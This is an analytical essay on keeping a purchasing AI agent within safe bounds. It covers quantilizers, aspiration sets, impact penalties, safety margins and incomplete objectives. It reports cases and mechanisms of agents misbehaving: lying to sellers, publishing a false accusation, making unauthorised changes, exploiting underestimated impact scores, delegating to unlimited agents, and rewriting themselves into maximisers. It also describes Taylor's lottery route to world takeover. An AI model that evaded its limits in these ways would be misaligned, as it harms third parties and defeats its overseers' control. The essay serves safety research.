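A designer may have several candidate models and not know which are safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that draws an answer from one of the models at random and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely each model is to produce it. The designer has to specify how many of the models are safe, but not which ones. If the algorithm accepts nothing within a fixed number of rounds, it abstains. For a purchasing agent, abstaining would mean leaving the purchase to a person, which is a small burden if it happens once a month but a large one if it happens every day.

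### Ranges in place of a best price

A quantilizer still ranks plans by price. The aspiration-based design of Dima and colleagues has no ranking. The user describes a set of acceptable results, and the agent has to make its expected result fall inside that set. In their example, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost of c, the set is

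{(o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}

The agent never combines the fruit and the cost into a single score. The set of acceptable results must be convex, which means that every average of two acceptable results is also acceptable.

A split objective in this form might ask for an expected price between $74 and $76 and an expected impact of at most 4. That price range is demanding, since an even split of the surplus would give $80. Plan B meets the objective, but Plan C doesn't because its price of $68 is below the range. The agent avoids Plan C's lie without detecting it, because saving another $7 wouldn't help it meet the objective.

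The agent can still end up telling the lie if it chooses between plans at random. If it chooses plan C 68 per cent of the time and plan A otherwise, its expected price is $75 and its expected impact is 2.4. Choosing plan D once in 13 purchases and plan B otherwise gives $74 and 3.5. Both mixtures are inside the set. SatisfIA, the project behind this work, describes a much worse case. An agent that has to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with odds set so that the expected temperature is right.

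The paper's algorithm addresses this by choosing carefully among the many ways of meeting the target. It first finds a few reference policies, which are complete ways of acting whose expected results surround a point in the target set. For two quantities, such as price and impact, it needs three. Plans A, C and D would do, because they form a triangle around plan B on a graph of price against impact. The agent uses these policies to work out what it can achieve, but it does not have to follow any of them. At each step, it picks several candidate actions and sets their probabilities so that its expected result stays within the target. After seeing what happens, it works out a new target for the rest of the task.

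Safety criteria can guide the choice of candidates. The agent can prefer actions that make the final result less variable, which favours plan B over either mixture. It can also stay close to a default way of acting, or avoid situations where it could throw its surroundings into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against taking any of these criteria to an extreme, since that would bring back the problems of maximising. They suggest favouring safer actions but keeping some randomness, arguing that a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

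The method can also limit the probability of particular events. For example, a designer could set a 1 per cent cap on the probability that the agent makes a false claim, provided there is a way to recognise false claims.

The algorithm is guaranteed to meet a feasible target if the agent's model of the world is correct. In a negotiation, that model has to predict how the seller will respond, and a seller has reasons to be unpredictable. The principal also needs to give another instruction in case the target isn't feasible. For example, no honest plan reaches $76 if the seller's costs are $80.

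The price range brings back some of the satisficer's weakness, since a seller who knows the range can ask for $76. The buyer would still keep $24 of the $40 surplus, but only because the designer guessed well. The other three versions don't require the designer to guess a good price.

| Rule | Choice among the four plans | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of $0.50 per unit of impact | D | $62.00 |
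| Average impact of at most 4 | C five times in six, D once in six | $67.00 |
| Ceiling of 4 on every plan | C | $68.00 |
| Thresholds before price | C | $68.00 |
| Limit of 4, then quantilize with q = 0.4 | B 88%, C 10%, A 2% | $74.52 |
| Aspiration set, choosing the least variable plan | B | $75.00 |

The rules that give up about $7 avoid most or all of the lying. If the impact score counted lies properly, plan C would break the limit, and an agent under the ceiling would choose plan B for $75. The quantilizer and the aspiration set are therefore most useful when the designer suspects the score has gaps.

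### Armstrong's satisficer and Taylor's objection

Each of these versions needs somebody to list what counts as impact. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, tried to do without such a list by having one agent design the satisficer and another decide whether to build it. He wanted a satisficer that would give little help to an agent maximising the same goal and little resistance to an agent working against that goal.

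Call the satisficer's goal u, and let v be some other goal that an agent might have, such as planting trees or increasing a supplier's profits. The designing agent wants u to be high and v to be low. It doesn't know what u and v are, only that it is easy to get close to the highest possible value of u. It can only produce a design. The checking agent wants v to be high and cares very slightly about u. Its only decision is whether to build the satisficer or veto it, and it decides as if it will later be released into the world to pursue v.

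The designing agent has no incentive to propose a satisficer that would raise v, and the checking agent vetoes any that would lower it, so only designs that leave v roughly unchanged get through. Because the designing agent doesn't know v, it has to produce a satisficer that would barely change almost any v. Armstrong hoped this would amount to a general requirement of low impact.

The scheme fits price bargaining badly because it needs a goal that the agent can almost fully achieve without much effort, and an agent bargaining on price can usually save more. Armstrong notes that a designer can put an arbitrary cap on any goal, but a cap on savings would turn the agent back into a satisficer on price.

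In a comment on Armstrong's post, Jessica Taylor interpreted the satisficer as getting as close as possible to the maximum of u while barely changing the expected value of v, for almost every v that the designing agent considers possible. This puts a ceiling on an enormous number of impact scores, one for each v. She doubted that it was safe, because if none of those goals comes close to human values, the satisficer could destroy what people care about without changing the expected value of any of those goals.

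Taylor raised the case of an agent that lobotomises everyone, which a list of goals with no concept of minds might not register. Armstrong answered that destroying human values on a large scale would mean destroying or neutralising humans. Without people to interfere, an agent pursuing almost any v would find its task easier. That would change the expected value of v, so the scheme would count it as a large impact even if nobody had defined the harm. Taylor agreed that this made sense once she understood that the checking agent expects to act in the future.

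She then described another way round the limit. The designing agent could work out how much of each v to expect if it did nothing. It could then set up a lottery among powerful agents, some pursuing a given v and others opposing it, and adjust the odds until the expected value of almost every v is unchanged. The winning agent would take over the world, probably with goals far from human values. Nobody in the exchange answered this objection.

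Taylor's lottery works because the extremes cancel out in the average, as they do in the mixture of an ice age and a greenhouse effect. A limit on every possible outcome would rule out the lottery, but it would also rule out most purchases, because each dollar the agent saves changes the outcome for at least one v, the seller's profit.

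## What counts as impact when an agent buys or sells

The impact scores in the comparison of four purchasing plans (1, 3, 3 and 9) were given, but in practice a designer has to work them out. Each score needs a unit, such as a message or a dollar, and a baseline situation to compare the agent's conduct with. Resources and actions are fairly easy to measure this way, but side effects are much harder.

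### Counting resources and actions

A designer can measure resources in dollars spent on computing, data and fees. The baseline is zero, because an agent that is switched off spends nothing. The 10,000 messages in the earlier example cost the principal $3, which would appear on a bill, but the hours the seller's staff spent reading them would not. An agent can also keep its own bill low by starting a second program that runs on someone else's account.

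To count actions, the designer has to decide what qualifies as one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a working paper on insuring agents, counts a step as an action only if it changes something outside the agent, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely and immediately undo the change. This excludes internal reasoning but includes payments, orders and emails. By this rule, an agent that drafts ten offers and sends one has taken one action.

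A count of actions treats a harmless message and a harmful one as equal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent whose contribution a software maintainer rejected because an AI had written it. The agent looked up information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination, which would count as one action. A purchasing agent with a limit of 40 messages could do more damage with one false accusation against a supplier than with 39 requests for a discount.

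The designer can make the count stricter by listing the actions the agent may take. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in SABENCH, a test with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, a program compares every change the language model made with a list of changes the user authorised. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. The list includes the reply but not a comment on the linked internal ticket.

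Eleven models made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, with rates ranging from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that met the user's goal, the rate was 12.8 per cent, but this includes ambiguous requests, where the goal counts as met automatically and the model should ask a question before changing anything. Without those requests the rate drops to 4.1 per cent, which is a better estimate of how often a model completes a clear task but also makes an unauthorised change. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the agent can reach every app but the user's request determines which ones it may change.

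SABENCH's results are easy to check because the program doesn't interpret language. It records which tool the model used, what it changed and whether the change reached an outsider, so it would not detect the lie in plan C, because an email to an authorised supplier about an authorised purchase is permitted whatever its content. The researchers describe their score as a measure of noncompliance, not of harm.

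### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a supplier stops making a part a month after the agent bought one. The purchase made no difference if the supplier had already decided to stop, but it had a serious side effect if the agent's low price caused the supplier to stop. The agent's log would look the same in both cases, so the designer needs to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the agent.

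Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. They give the AI the objective

U = u − μR

where u is its ordinary goal, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty matters. One way to calculate R starts with a long list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each possible combination of values, the AI estimates the probability if it is on and the probability if it is off. R is the largest difference between the two.

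"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" suggests that the list of variables used to measure an AI's impact would need millions or billions of entries, so that a powerful AI couldn't take control of much without disturbing some of them. The measure is meant to ignore trivial effects, but it might also ignore the closure of one small supplier. Setting μ, the weight on the impact penalty, is also risky. A designer could start with a μ so high that the AI does nothing and lower it gradually, but the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

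Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the options that an action closes off. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of situation x from situation s. It is 1 if the agent is already there and gets smaller the more steps the agent needs. If s is the current situation and s′ is the baseline, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = the average over all situations x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

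An agent that breaks a hundred vases makes more situations unreachable than one that breaks a single vase, so it gets a larger penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives both agents the maximum penalty.

Attainable utility preservation replaces situations with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals and ask how much each action changes its ability to achieve them. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to achieve on goal i if it takes action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The definitions are

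PENALTY(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra goals don't have to include what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that as few as five could be enough, presumably because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. Both teams ran their experiments in tiny grid worlds with crates, vases and conveyor belts. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version of their measure isn't practical in anything more complex.

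The grid worlds showed that a badly chosen baseline can give an agent strange incentives. In one of them, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. An agent that has to keep the world as it was at the start takes the dish away before the customer can eat it. A purchasing agent with that baseline might try to stop other firms from buying a supplier's stock.

In one example, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. If its impact is measured against a world where it never acted, it saves the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A purchasing agent could similarly buy a part, get credit for the purchase and then return the part. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers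 to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this also removes the agent's incentive to undo its effects when it should. An agent that has asked five suppliers for quotes gains nothing by telling four of them that the order has gone elsewhere.

Doing nothing can also cause harm, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent driving on a motorway. Similarly, if an agent that has supplied a factory for a year stops ordering, production stops. If the baseline is inaction, the agent isn't penalised for any harm that the stoppage would have caused anyway. A more sensible baseline for a purchasing agent is an ordinary purchase, where a buyer gets one quote and pays the usual price. Chen requires the insurance contract to fix the default in advance, so that nobody can later choose the one that gives the lowest score.

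Little of this has carried over to language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have looked for language-model agents' side effects mostly during testing. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is an exception. It keeps the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models.

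Evidence about side effects in actual use comes largely from coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines reports of 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and 42 per cent of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Where the reports showed whether users had noticed the harm, 10 per cent noticed it only later and 8 per cent never did. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since such harm rarely gets reported. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found 1,372 episodes of damage to systems in real coding sessions, and only 3.6 per cent of them affected external state. These figures are a poor guide to how often a purchasing agent would cause harm outside its own firm, because nearly everything it does reaches another firm.

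### Why a good price can count as impact

Suppose the designer scores impact as how much the agent's cash changes compared with doing nothing. The seller has the machine part in stock, so the only cash that moves is the price. A buyer's agent that pays $80 scores 80, and bargaining the price down to $70 lowers its score to 70. A seller's agent that gets $80 also scores 80, but bargaining the price up to $90 raises its score to 90. A limit of 85 therefore doesn't restrict how hard the buyer's agent can bargain, but the seller's agent has to refuse $90.

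Attainable utility preservation has the same effect if holding cash is the only extra goal. For an agent with $1,000, the scaled penalty for buying falls from 0.08 at $80 to 0.07 at $70, while the penalty for selling rises from 0.08 at $80 to 0.09 at $90. The penalty covers gains as well as losses because Turner and colleagues wanted agents to accept being switched off. If only losses counted, an agent could avoid shutdown without penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve.

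Other ways of scoring the same trades give different results. The table uses the earlier values, with the part worth $100 to the buyer and $60 to the seller.

| Impact score | Buyer pays $80 | Buyer pays $70 | Seller gets $80 | Seller gets $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the agent's cash | 80 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Loss of the agent's cash | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Principal's gain from the trade | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
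| Both sides' gains added together | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The third score penalizes the agent for getting a good price, whether it is buying or selling. The last score is the surplus, which is the same at any price from $60 to $100.

Replacing the limit with a charge doesn't help. Suppose each agent's objective includes a charge of 25 cents for every dollar its cash changes. Buying at price p is then worth 100 − 1.25p, so the buyer's agent won't pay more than $80. Selling is worth 0.75p − 60, so the seller's agent won't accept less than $80. At that price, the two agents' charges use up the whole $40 surplus, and a higher rate would prevent the sale.

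The split objective therefore has to leave price out of the impact score. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's designs provides a precedent. It excludes the message the AI sends from the penalty, because an AI that avoided every effect would be useless. The design measures impact against a world where something else sent the same message. For a purchase at $70, the comparison would be with a world where somebody else bought the part at $70.

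Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the exclusion doesn't make the message safe, and it doesn't make a price safe either. If selling at $70 puts the supplier out of business, that happens whoever the buyer is, so the two worlds look the same and the agent's impact score is zero.

### When a price does real harm

Economists distinguish pecuniary effects, which work through prices, from real effects, which use up or damage something. When city-dwellers buying second homes push up prices in a village, local buyers lose and local sellers gain. If a factory pollutes a river, the damage is not a gain to anyone else. Economists usually apply these terms to effects on third parties, but the difference between paying $80 and $70 for the part is also pecuniary. At the lower price, the seller loses $10, the buyer gains $10, and the part still goes to the same factory.

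The buyer's gain and the seller's loss cancel in dollars, which supports leaving price out, but a dollar matters more to some people than to others. A one-person workshop that earns $100 a week loses a tenth of its income when the price drops by $10, while a large manufacturer would barely notice the saving. The usual economic test of efficiency ignores this difference. A designer could tell the agent to bargain less hard with poor sellers, but then every seller would have a reason to claim to be poor.

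Price changes can also do real damage when people cannot insure against them. The title of Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) makes this point: *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. A contingent claim, such as an insurance policy, is a right to payment if a particular event happens. A workshop with insurance against a bad year might survive low prices that would force an uninsured one to sell its machines.

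Hard bargaining can also affect third parties by reducing how much they can borrow. *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions* (Davila and Korinek, 2018) distinguishes between harm caused by missing insurance and harm caused by borrowing limits that depend on prices. Suppose a firm owns ten machines worth $80,000 each and its bank will lend half their value, or $400,000. If hard bargaining in sales of similar machines lowers the valuation to $70,000 each, the firm can borrow $50,000 less, even though it took no part in those sales.

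Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, argue more broadly that in such economies there is almost always some tax that would make people better off without making anyone worse off. Most negotiations involve imperfect information, so an agent's designer can't assume that pecuniary effects are harmless. But the result is about whole markets and doesn't show that one cheap purchase does noticeable harm.

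A buyer with market power can also prevent useful trades. Suppose three suppliers can each make one part, at costs of $60, $65 and $85, and the only buyer values each part at $100. If the buyer has to pay everyone the same price, it gains $45 by paying $85 for all three and $70 by paying $65 for two. It therefore buys two, and a trade worth $15 never happens. If its agent could learn each supplier's cost and bargain separately, it would buy all three parts and gain up to $90. In this case, harder bargaining would save the third trade but leave the suppliers with almost no profit.

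When the agent doesn't know the costs, hard bargaining can make more talks fail, as it did when the trained buyer in the Amazon experiment faced a GPT-5.4 seller. Each failure over the machine part would destroy $40 of value. But if the baseline is doing nothing, a failed deal counts as almost no impact, because doing nothing would also have led to no sale.

This suggests a narrower exclusion, in which the designer leaves out the money that changes hands but still counts its consequences, such as a lost sale or a closed workshop, against a baseline of buying at the usual price. To stay within its limit, the agent then has to predict how its price will affect the seller. Those predictions are much harder to check than a count of messages.

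### Many small trades

Suppose a supplier sells 1,000 parts a year. Each costs $60 to make, and the supplier has $15,000 of overheads. At $80 a part it makes $5,000, and at $70 it loses $5,000. It can sell up to 500 parts at the lower price without losing money. Each purchase at $70 reduces the supplier's income by only $10, so none of them looks harmful, but together they can put it out of business. An agent that makes a new comparison for each purchase treats the damage from earlier ones as part of the baseline.

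Chen's insurance scheme deals with this by keeping a running total. If E is the exposure so far and an action adds ΔE, the charge for that action is

Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

where Φ converts total exposure into a charge. When the charges for a series of actions are added together, the terms in the middle cancel, leaving only Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ(E) = E², for example, an exposure of 10 costs 100 whether it comes from one large order or ten small ones.

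This works only if all the actions count toward the same total. Two accounts with an exposure of 5 each get penalties of 25, or 50 together, while one account with an exposure of 10 gets a penalty of 100. Chen acknowledges this gap and suggests adding up exposure across companies under common control and over rolling time periods. The proof also assumes that the risk depends on the total and not on the order of the actions.

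A purchasing agent could keep a similar total for each supplier. The designer might let it save at most $5,000 a year compared with the supplier's usual price, because that is the most this supplier can afford to lose. But if the usual price is $80, the agent would reach that limit after buying 500 parts at $70. It would then have no reason to bargain with that supplier until the next year, and would again be a satisficer that accepts $80 as good enough.

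The limit also fails if the savings go to different firms. If ten firms each buy 100 parts at $70, each saves $1,000, well under the $5,000 limit, and the supplier still closes. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that many low-impact AIs could have a large effect together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, though they call this a patch for one problem. This indifference might stop purchasing agents from planning together, but ten agents that ignore one another can still cost the same supplier $10,000.

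## What a price maximiser does to a limit on impact

A limit of 40 messages caps how many messages a purchasing agent can send, but the agent still searches just as thoroughly within that limit. A critic can argue that the split objective therefore brings back the unbounded optimisation that satisficing was supposed to prevent. On this view, the agent uses its whole allowance when more impact would get a better price, and among the plans that fit the allowance, it favours those whose impact the measure underestimates. It doesn't protect anything the designer forgot to list, and it may hand the work to another agent that has no limits. There is some truth in all of these objections, but a designer can answer much of the criticism by accepting a slightly worse price.

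### What one more unit of impact is worth

Suppose the seller of the machine part starts at $90, and every unit of impact takes $3 off the price until it reaches the seller's cost of $60. The part is worth $100 to the buyer, so a plan with impact x gains 10 + 3x. With a limit of L, somewhere below 10, the agent has to

maximise 10 + 3x, subject to x ≤ L

The standard method, due to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the limit with a charge of λ for each unit above it:

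ℒ(x, λ) = 10 + 3x − λ(x − L)

At the best plan, a small change in x makes no difference to this total, so 3 − λ = 0 and the charge λ is $3. The charge can't be negative, and λ(x − L) must equal zero, so either the charge is zero or the agent is exactly at the limit. Since the charge is $3, x equals L. The agent pays $78 with a limit of 4 and $75 with a limit of 5.

The $3 is the limit's shadow price, which is the value of relaxing the limit by one unit. A limit is binding if it changes the agent's choice, so the agent could get a better price if the limit were relaxed far enough.

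Now suppose that only offers, not impact, affect the price. The gain no longer depends on x, so λ is zero and the agent gains nothing from a looser limit. It also has no reason to keep its impact low, because every plan within the limit that makes the same offers gets the same price. The designer should add a rule that breaks ties in favour of the plan with less impact.

Real negotiations probably fall between these cases, with the first few messages helping more than later ones. If the gain is 10 + 8x − x², the shadow price of a limit L is 8 − 2L dollars when L is below 4 and zero otherwise. That is $4 at a limit of 2 and $2 at a limit of 3. The agent pays $75 under a limit of 3 and $74 with no limit, so this fairly strict limit costs the principal only $1.

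The agent doesn't always use its whole impact allowance. In the table of four plans, the limit of 4 was binding because it ruled out the $62 plan, which needed an impact of 9. The agent chose a plan with an impact of 3, and raising the limit to 5 would not have got it a better price. When the agent can vary its impact smoothly, though, it will usually reach the limit.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, give some idea of how often this happens. They had a program choose the cheapest settings for two simulated chemical plants, subject to a limit that another program had learned from data. The chosen settings were at the limit, to within a millionth, in 64 per cent of cases for one plant and 70 per cent for the other.

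An agent that always reaches the limit does no harm if the limit itself is harmless. It can do harm if a designer sets a limit of 40 messages expecting most purchases to take five, because the agent will send all 40 whenever the fortieth still saves a cent.

The shadow price also grows with the size of the order. On 1,000 parts it is $3,000, so any way around the limit is worth a thousand times more than on one part.

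### Errors in the impact measure

Suppose a plan's price is $90 minus $3 for every unit of true impact, and the measure gives three plans a score of 4. Their true impacts are 3, 4 and 5, so their prices are $81, $78 and $75. All three appear to the agent to be within the limit of 4, so it picks the cheapest, which has a true impact of 5. The agent exceeds the limit even though the measure is right on average across the three plans.

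The agent can exploit the error without knowing about it or intending to, because it looks for low prices and the low price is a sign of hidden impact.

More searching makes this worse. Suppose every plan with a score of 4 is equally likely to have a true impact of 3, 4 or 5. An agent that takes the first permitted plan exceeds the limit one time in three. A maximiser exceeds it 70 per cent of the time if it compares three such plans, and 98 per cent of the time if it compares ten. It will also find rarer and larger errors. If one plan in a thousand really has an impact of 10, an agent that compares 5,000 plans has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and that plan gets the lowest possible price.

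The agent tends to choose the plan with the largest error only because impact lowers the price. If only offers affected the price, all three plans would cost the same and the agent would have no such tendency.

The test for the limit can also let through underestimated plans before the agent compares any prices. Suppose some plans have a true impact of 4.5, and the measure is one unit too high or too low with equal probability. Half of these plans score 5.5 and fail, and the other half score 3.5 and pass, so all those that pass do so because the measure underestimated them. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) describes this as an instance of the "optimizer's curse" and shows that it occurs even when the estimate for each plan is right on average. A satisficer that has to stay within a measured limit faces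 the same problem, but doesn't make it worse by looking for the lowest price.

Thind and colleagues measured how much protection a safety margin loses when an optimiser chooses the plan. They set the margin with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find a margin large enough for a chosen share of random cases, here 90 per cent. On the two chemical plants, the margin covered at least 89.5 per cent of random settings in all 30 runs. Coverage at the settings the optimiser chose fell below 90 per cent in 26 of those runs and was 17 per cent in the worst.

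The researchers also tested random settings as close to the limit as the chosen ones. In almost every run the margin covered the random settings better, by 12 to 70 percentage points, so closeness to the limit doesn't explain the loss. When they changed the objective to pull the optimiser away from the limit, coverage at the chosen settings rose to 100 per cent in 28 of the 30 runs.

In a separate experiment that included a water network, the margin hardly reduced the number of unsafe choices.

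| Simulated system | Unsafe choices without a margin | Unsafe choices with a 90% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

These figures are good evidence that a measure which works well on typical plans can be badly wrong about the plans an optimiser selects. They concern a reactor, which doesn't bargain, so a designer can't use them to estimate how often a purchasing agent would exceed its limit.

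### Safety margins and limits on bad outcomes

The simplest response is to set a stricter limit than the designer needs. If the measure is never wrong by more than one unit, a designer who wants a true impact of at most 4 can permit only plans that score 3 or less. The maximiser will still look for an underestimated plan, but no permitted plan can have a true impact above 4. It then pays $78, compared with the $75 it would have paid under a perfect measure and the intended limit.

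A safety margin works only if the designer knows how large the error in the impact score can be. If a plan scores 4 but has a real impact of 10, the margin would have to be 6, and a limit of 4 would then permit nothing.

Larger margins also worsen the optimiser's results. When Thind and colleagues raised the intended coverage from 90 to 99 per cent, one of their two learned models finally covered the optimiser's choices, but the results were 20 to 26 per cent worse by the optimiser's own objective. The other model, a neural network, still did not cover the choices adequately.

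Their own method sets the margin by checking the plans the optimiser chooses. They run the optimiser on a sample of 300 tasks and find out the true result of each choice. If at most 19 of the 300 choices break the limit, they certify the margin for a failure rate of no more than 12 per cent. They then tested 22 certified margins on new tasks, and the highest failure rate was 5 per cent. Eight margins that had failed certification had failure rates between 13 and 20 per cent.

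For a purchasing agent, this would mean investigating 300 completed purchases, including effects that the impact score doesn't measure well. Choosing a margin took another 1,500 checks in the experiment. The certificate applies only to the same optimiser and to tasks like those in the sample, so the firm would have to repeat the work after replacing the agent's model. A change in suppliers' behaviour could also invalidate the certificate.

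A designer also has to decide which bad outcomes the limit should prevent. A limit on the average is weak, as an example from Kim and Jang shows. Two steps each add 0 or 1 to a total, with equal probability, so the total averages 1 whether or not the steps are independent. If one coin toss decides both steps, the total is 0 or 2 and exceeds a budget of 1 half the time, but if each step has its own toss, the total exceeds the budget only a quarter of the time.

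The gap widens with more steps. Over ten steps, a budget of 9 fails half the time with one shared toss and about one time in a thousand with a separate toss for each step. A firm that uses one flawed impact measure for all its purchases is closer to the shared toss, because the errors all go in the same direction and don't cancel.

Kim and Jang recommend a chance constraint, which permits a plan only if the probability of exceeding the budget is below a stated level:

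Pr(impact > L) ≤ ε

A manager can say what ε means in a chance constraint, but the constraint ignores the size of an overrun. Suppose a plan has an impact of 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and an impact of 200 in the other. Its average impact is just under 3, so it passes an average limit of 4, and it also passes a chance constraint with ε at 5 per cent. A limit of 4 on conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases, rules the plan out because that average is about 41. A strict worst-case limit would also rule it out, along with any plan that has even a tiny chance of exceeding the limit.

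The designer has to estimate these probabilities from data, which adds another error. Kim and Jang prove a bound on this error for a fixed list of plans. In one of their tests, with 349 people and 17 plans, a tolerance of 20 per cent came with a guarantee of about 30 per cent. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of plans, so a list a million times as long would raise the guarantee from about 30 to about 37 per cent, which should partly reassure a designer who worries about very thorough searches. But the proof assumes independent observations of every plan's true cost, and an agent that writes its own messages doesn't choose from a tested list.

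### Harms that the designer didn't list

Better measurement doesn't help with a harm that nobody measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically, with a person who cares about n features of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them.

In the model, the person's utility U rises with every feature. Resources are scarce, so the only possible combinations s are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every feature. Each feature has a minimum value. The agent's objective includes only some of the features and rises with each of them. The agent keeps increasing this objective towards its highest possible value.

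The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles under this optimisation, every unmentioned feature ends up at its floor. If an unmentioned feature were above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. This would increase its score, so the world would not have settled.

That result may be harmless if the floors are high. The second theorem describes when it is harmful. The main condition is that, for any level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or brings utility below u. By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete objective of this kind and every feature it leaves out, some floor is low enough that optimisation eventually brings the person's utility down to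 u or less. Since u can be any number, the possible loss has no bound.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16 (these starting values are invented). If the system is scored only on revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the system continues until the first two are at about 7.1 and the others are at 0, which brings the total down to 14.1, lower than at the start.

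The theorem needs changes before it applies to a purchasing agent. In the model, lowering any feature frees something the agent can use. In a purchase, misleading the supplier may lower the price, but polluting a river usually won't. The model also lets optimisation continue indefinitely, whereas the seller of the machine part won't go below $60. These differences limit the danger to unlisted harms that help the agent bargain. The warning still applies to those harms, because the agent would do any amount of unlisted damage to save one more cent.

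One of the paper's remedies is to hold every unmentioned feature constant, so that any gain in the agent's score is a real gain for the person. Impact limits aim for this ideal, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is hard to achieve when the features are numerous and unknown.

Another remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and give the agent a new objective or switch it off. This alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the agent could destroy a great deal of something its objective leaves out for a tiny gain before the first check. The safest choice would then be to switch it off immediately. The remedy works if the agent never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough. At each check, the person should tell it to improve the features that matter most at that moment relative to the resources they require. This guarantees an improvement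 until the next check, provided some features matter more than others.

The two remedies work best together. If the objective at each check includes only the features that matter most and least relative to their cost, and the agent holds everything else constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

For a purchasing agent, regular checks could mean that a manager reviews each batch of purchases and adjusts the limits. The size of the batch matters as much as the quality of the review, because an agent that can make 1,000 purchases before anyone looks can repeat a mistake 1,000 times.

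A default-deny list is a practical way to approximate the first remedy. The designer lists the actions the agent may take, such as asking for a quote, making an offer or accepting one, and the software blocks all others. Leaving something off this list is usually less harmful than leaving something off a list of forbidden actions. The principal loses only a discount if the designer forgets to permit offers to pay early, whereas the agent may break into the seller's pricing system if the designer forgets to forbid it.

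The list can't prevent harm from an action it permits, such as an email that contains a lie.

### Passing the work to another agent

Limits on what an agent does may fail to cover what it gets others to do. The oldest version of this worry concerns satisficers. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that an agent able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach any threshold, which is to become a maximiser. If U is its goal and E stands for the expected value,

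E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

The inequality holds because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected value, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser. If rewriting itself is simple and its original plan is complicated, a satisficer may find it easier to succeed by becoming a maximiser.

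A comment under the post gives an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its threshold. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9 but can get 10 by refusing. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, so she expects 9, which meets her threshold.

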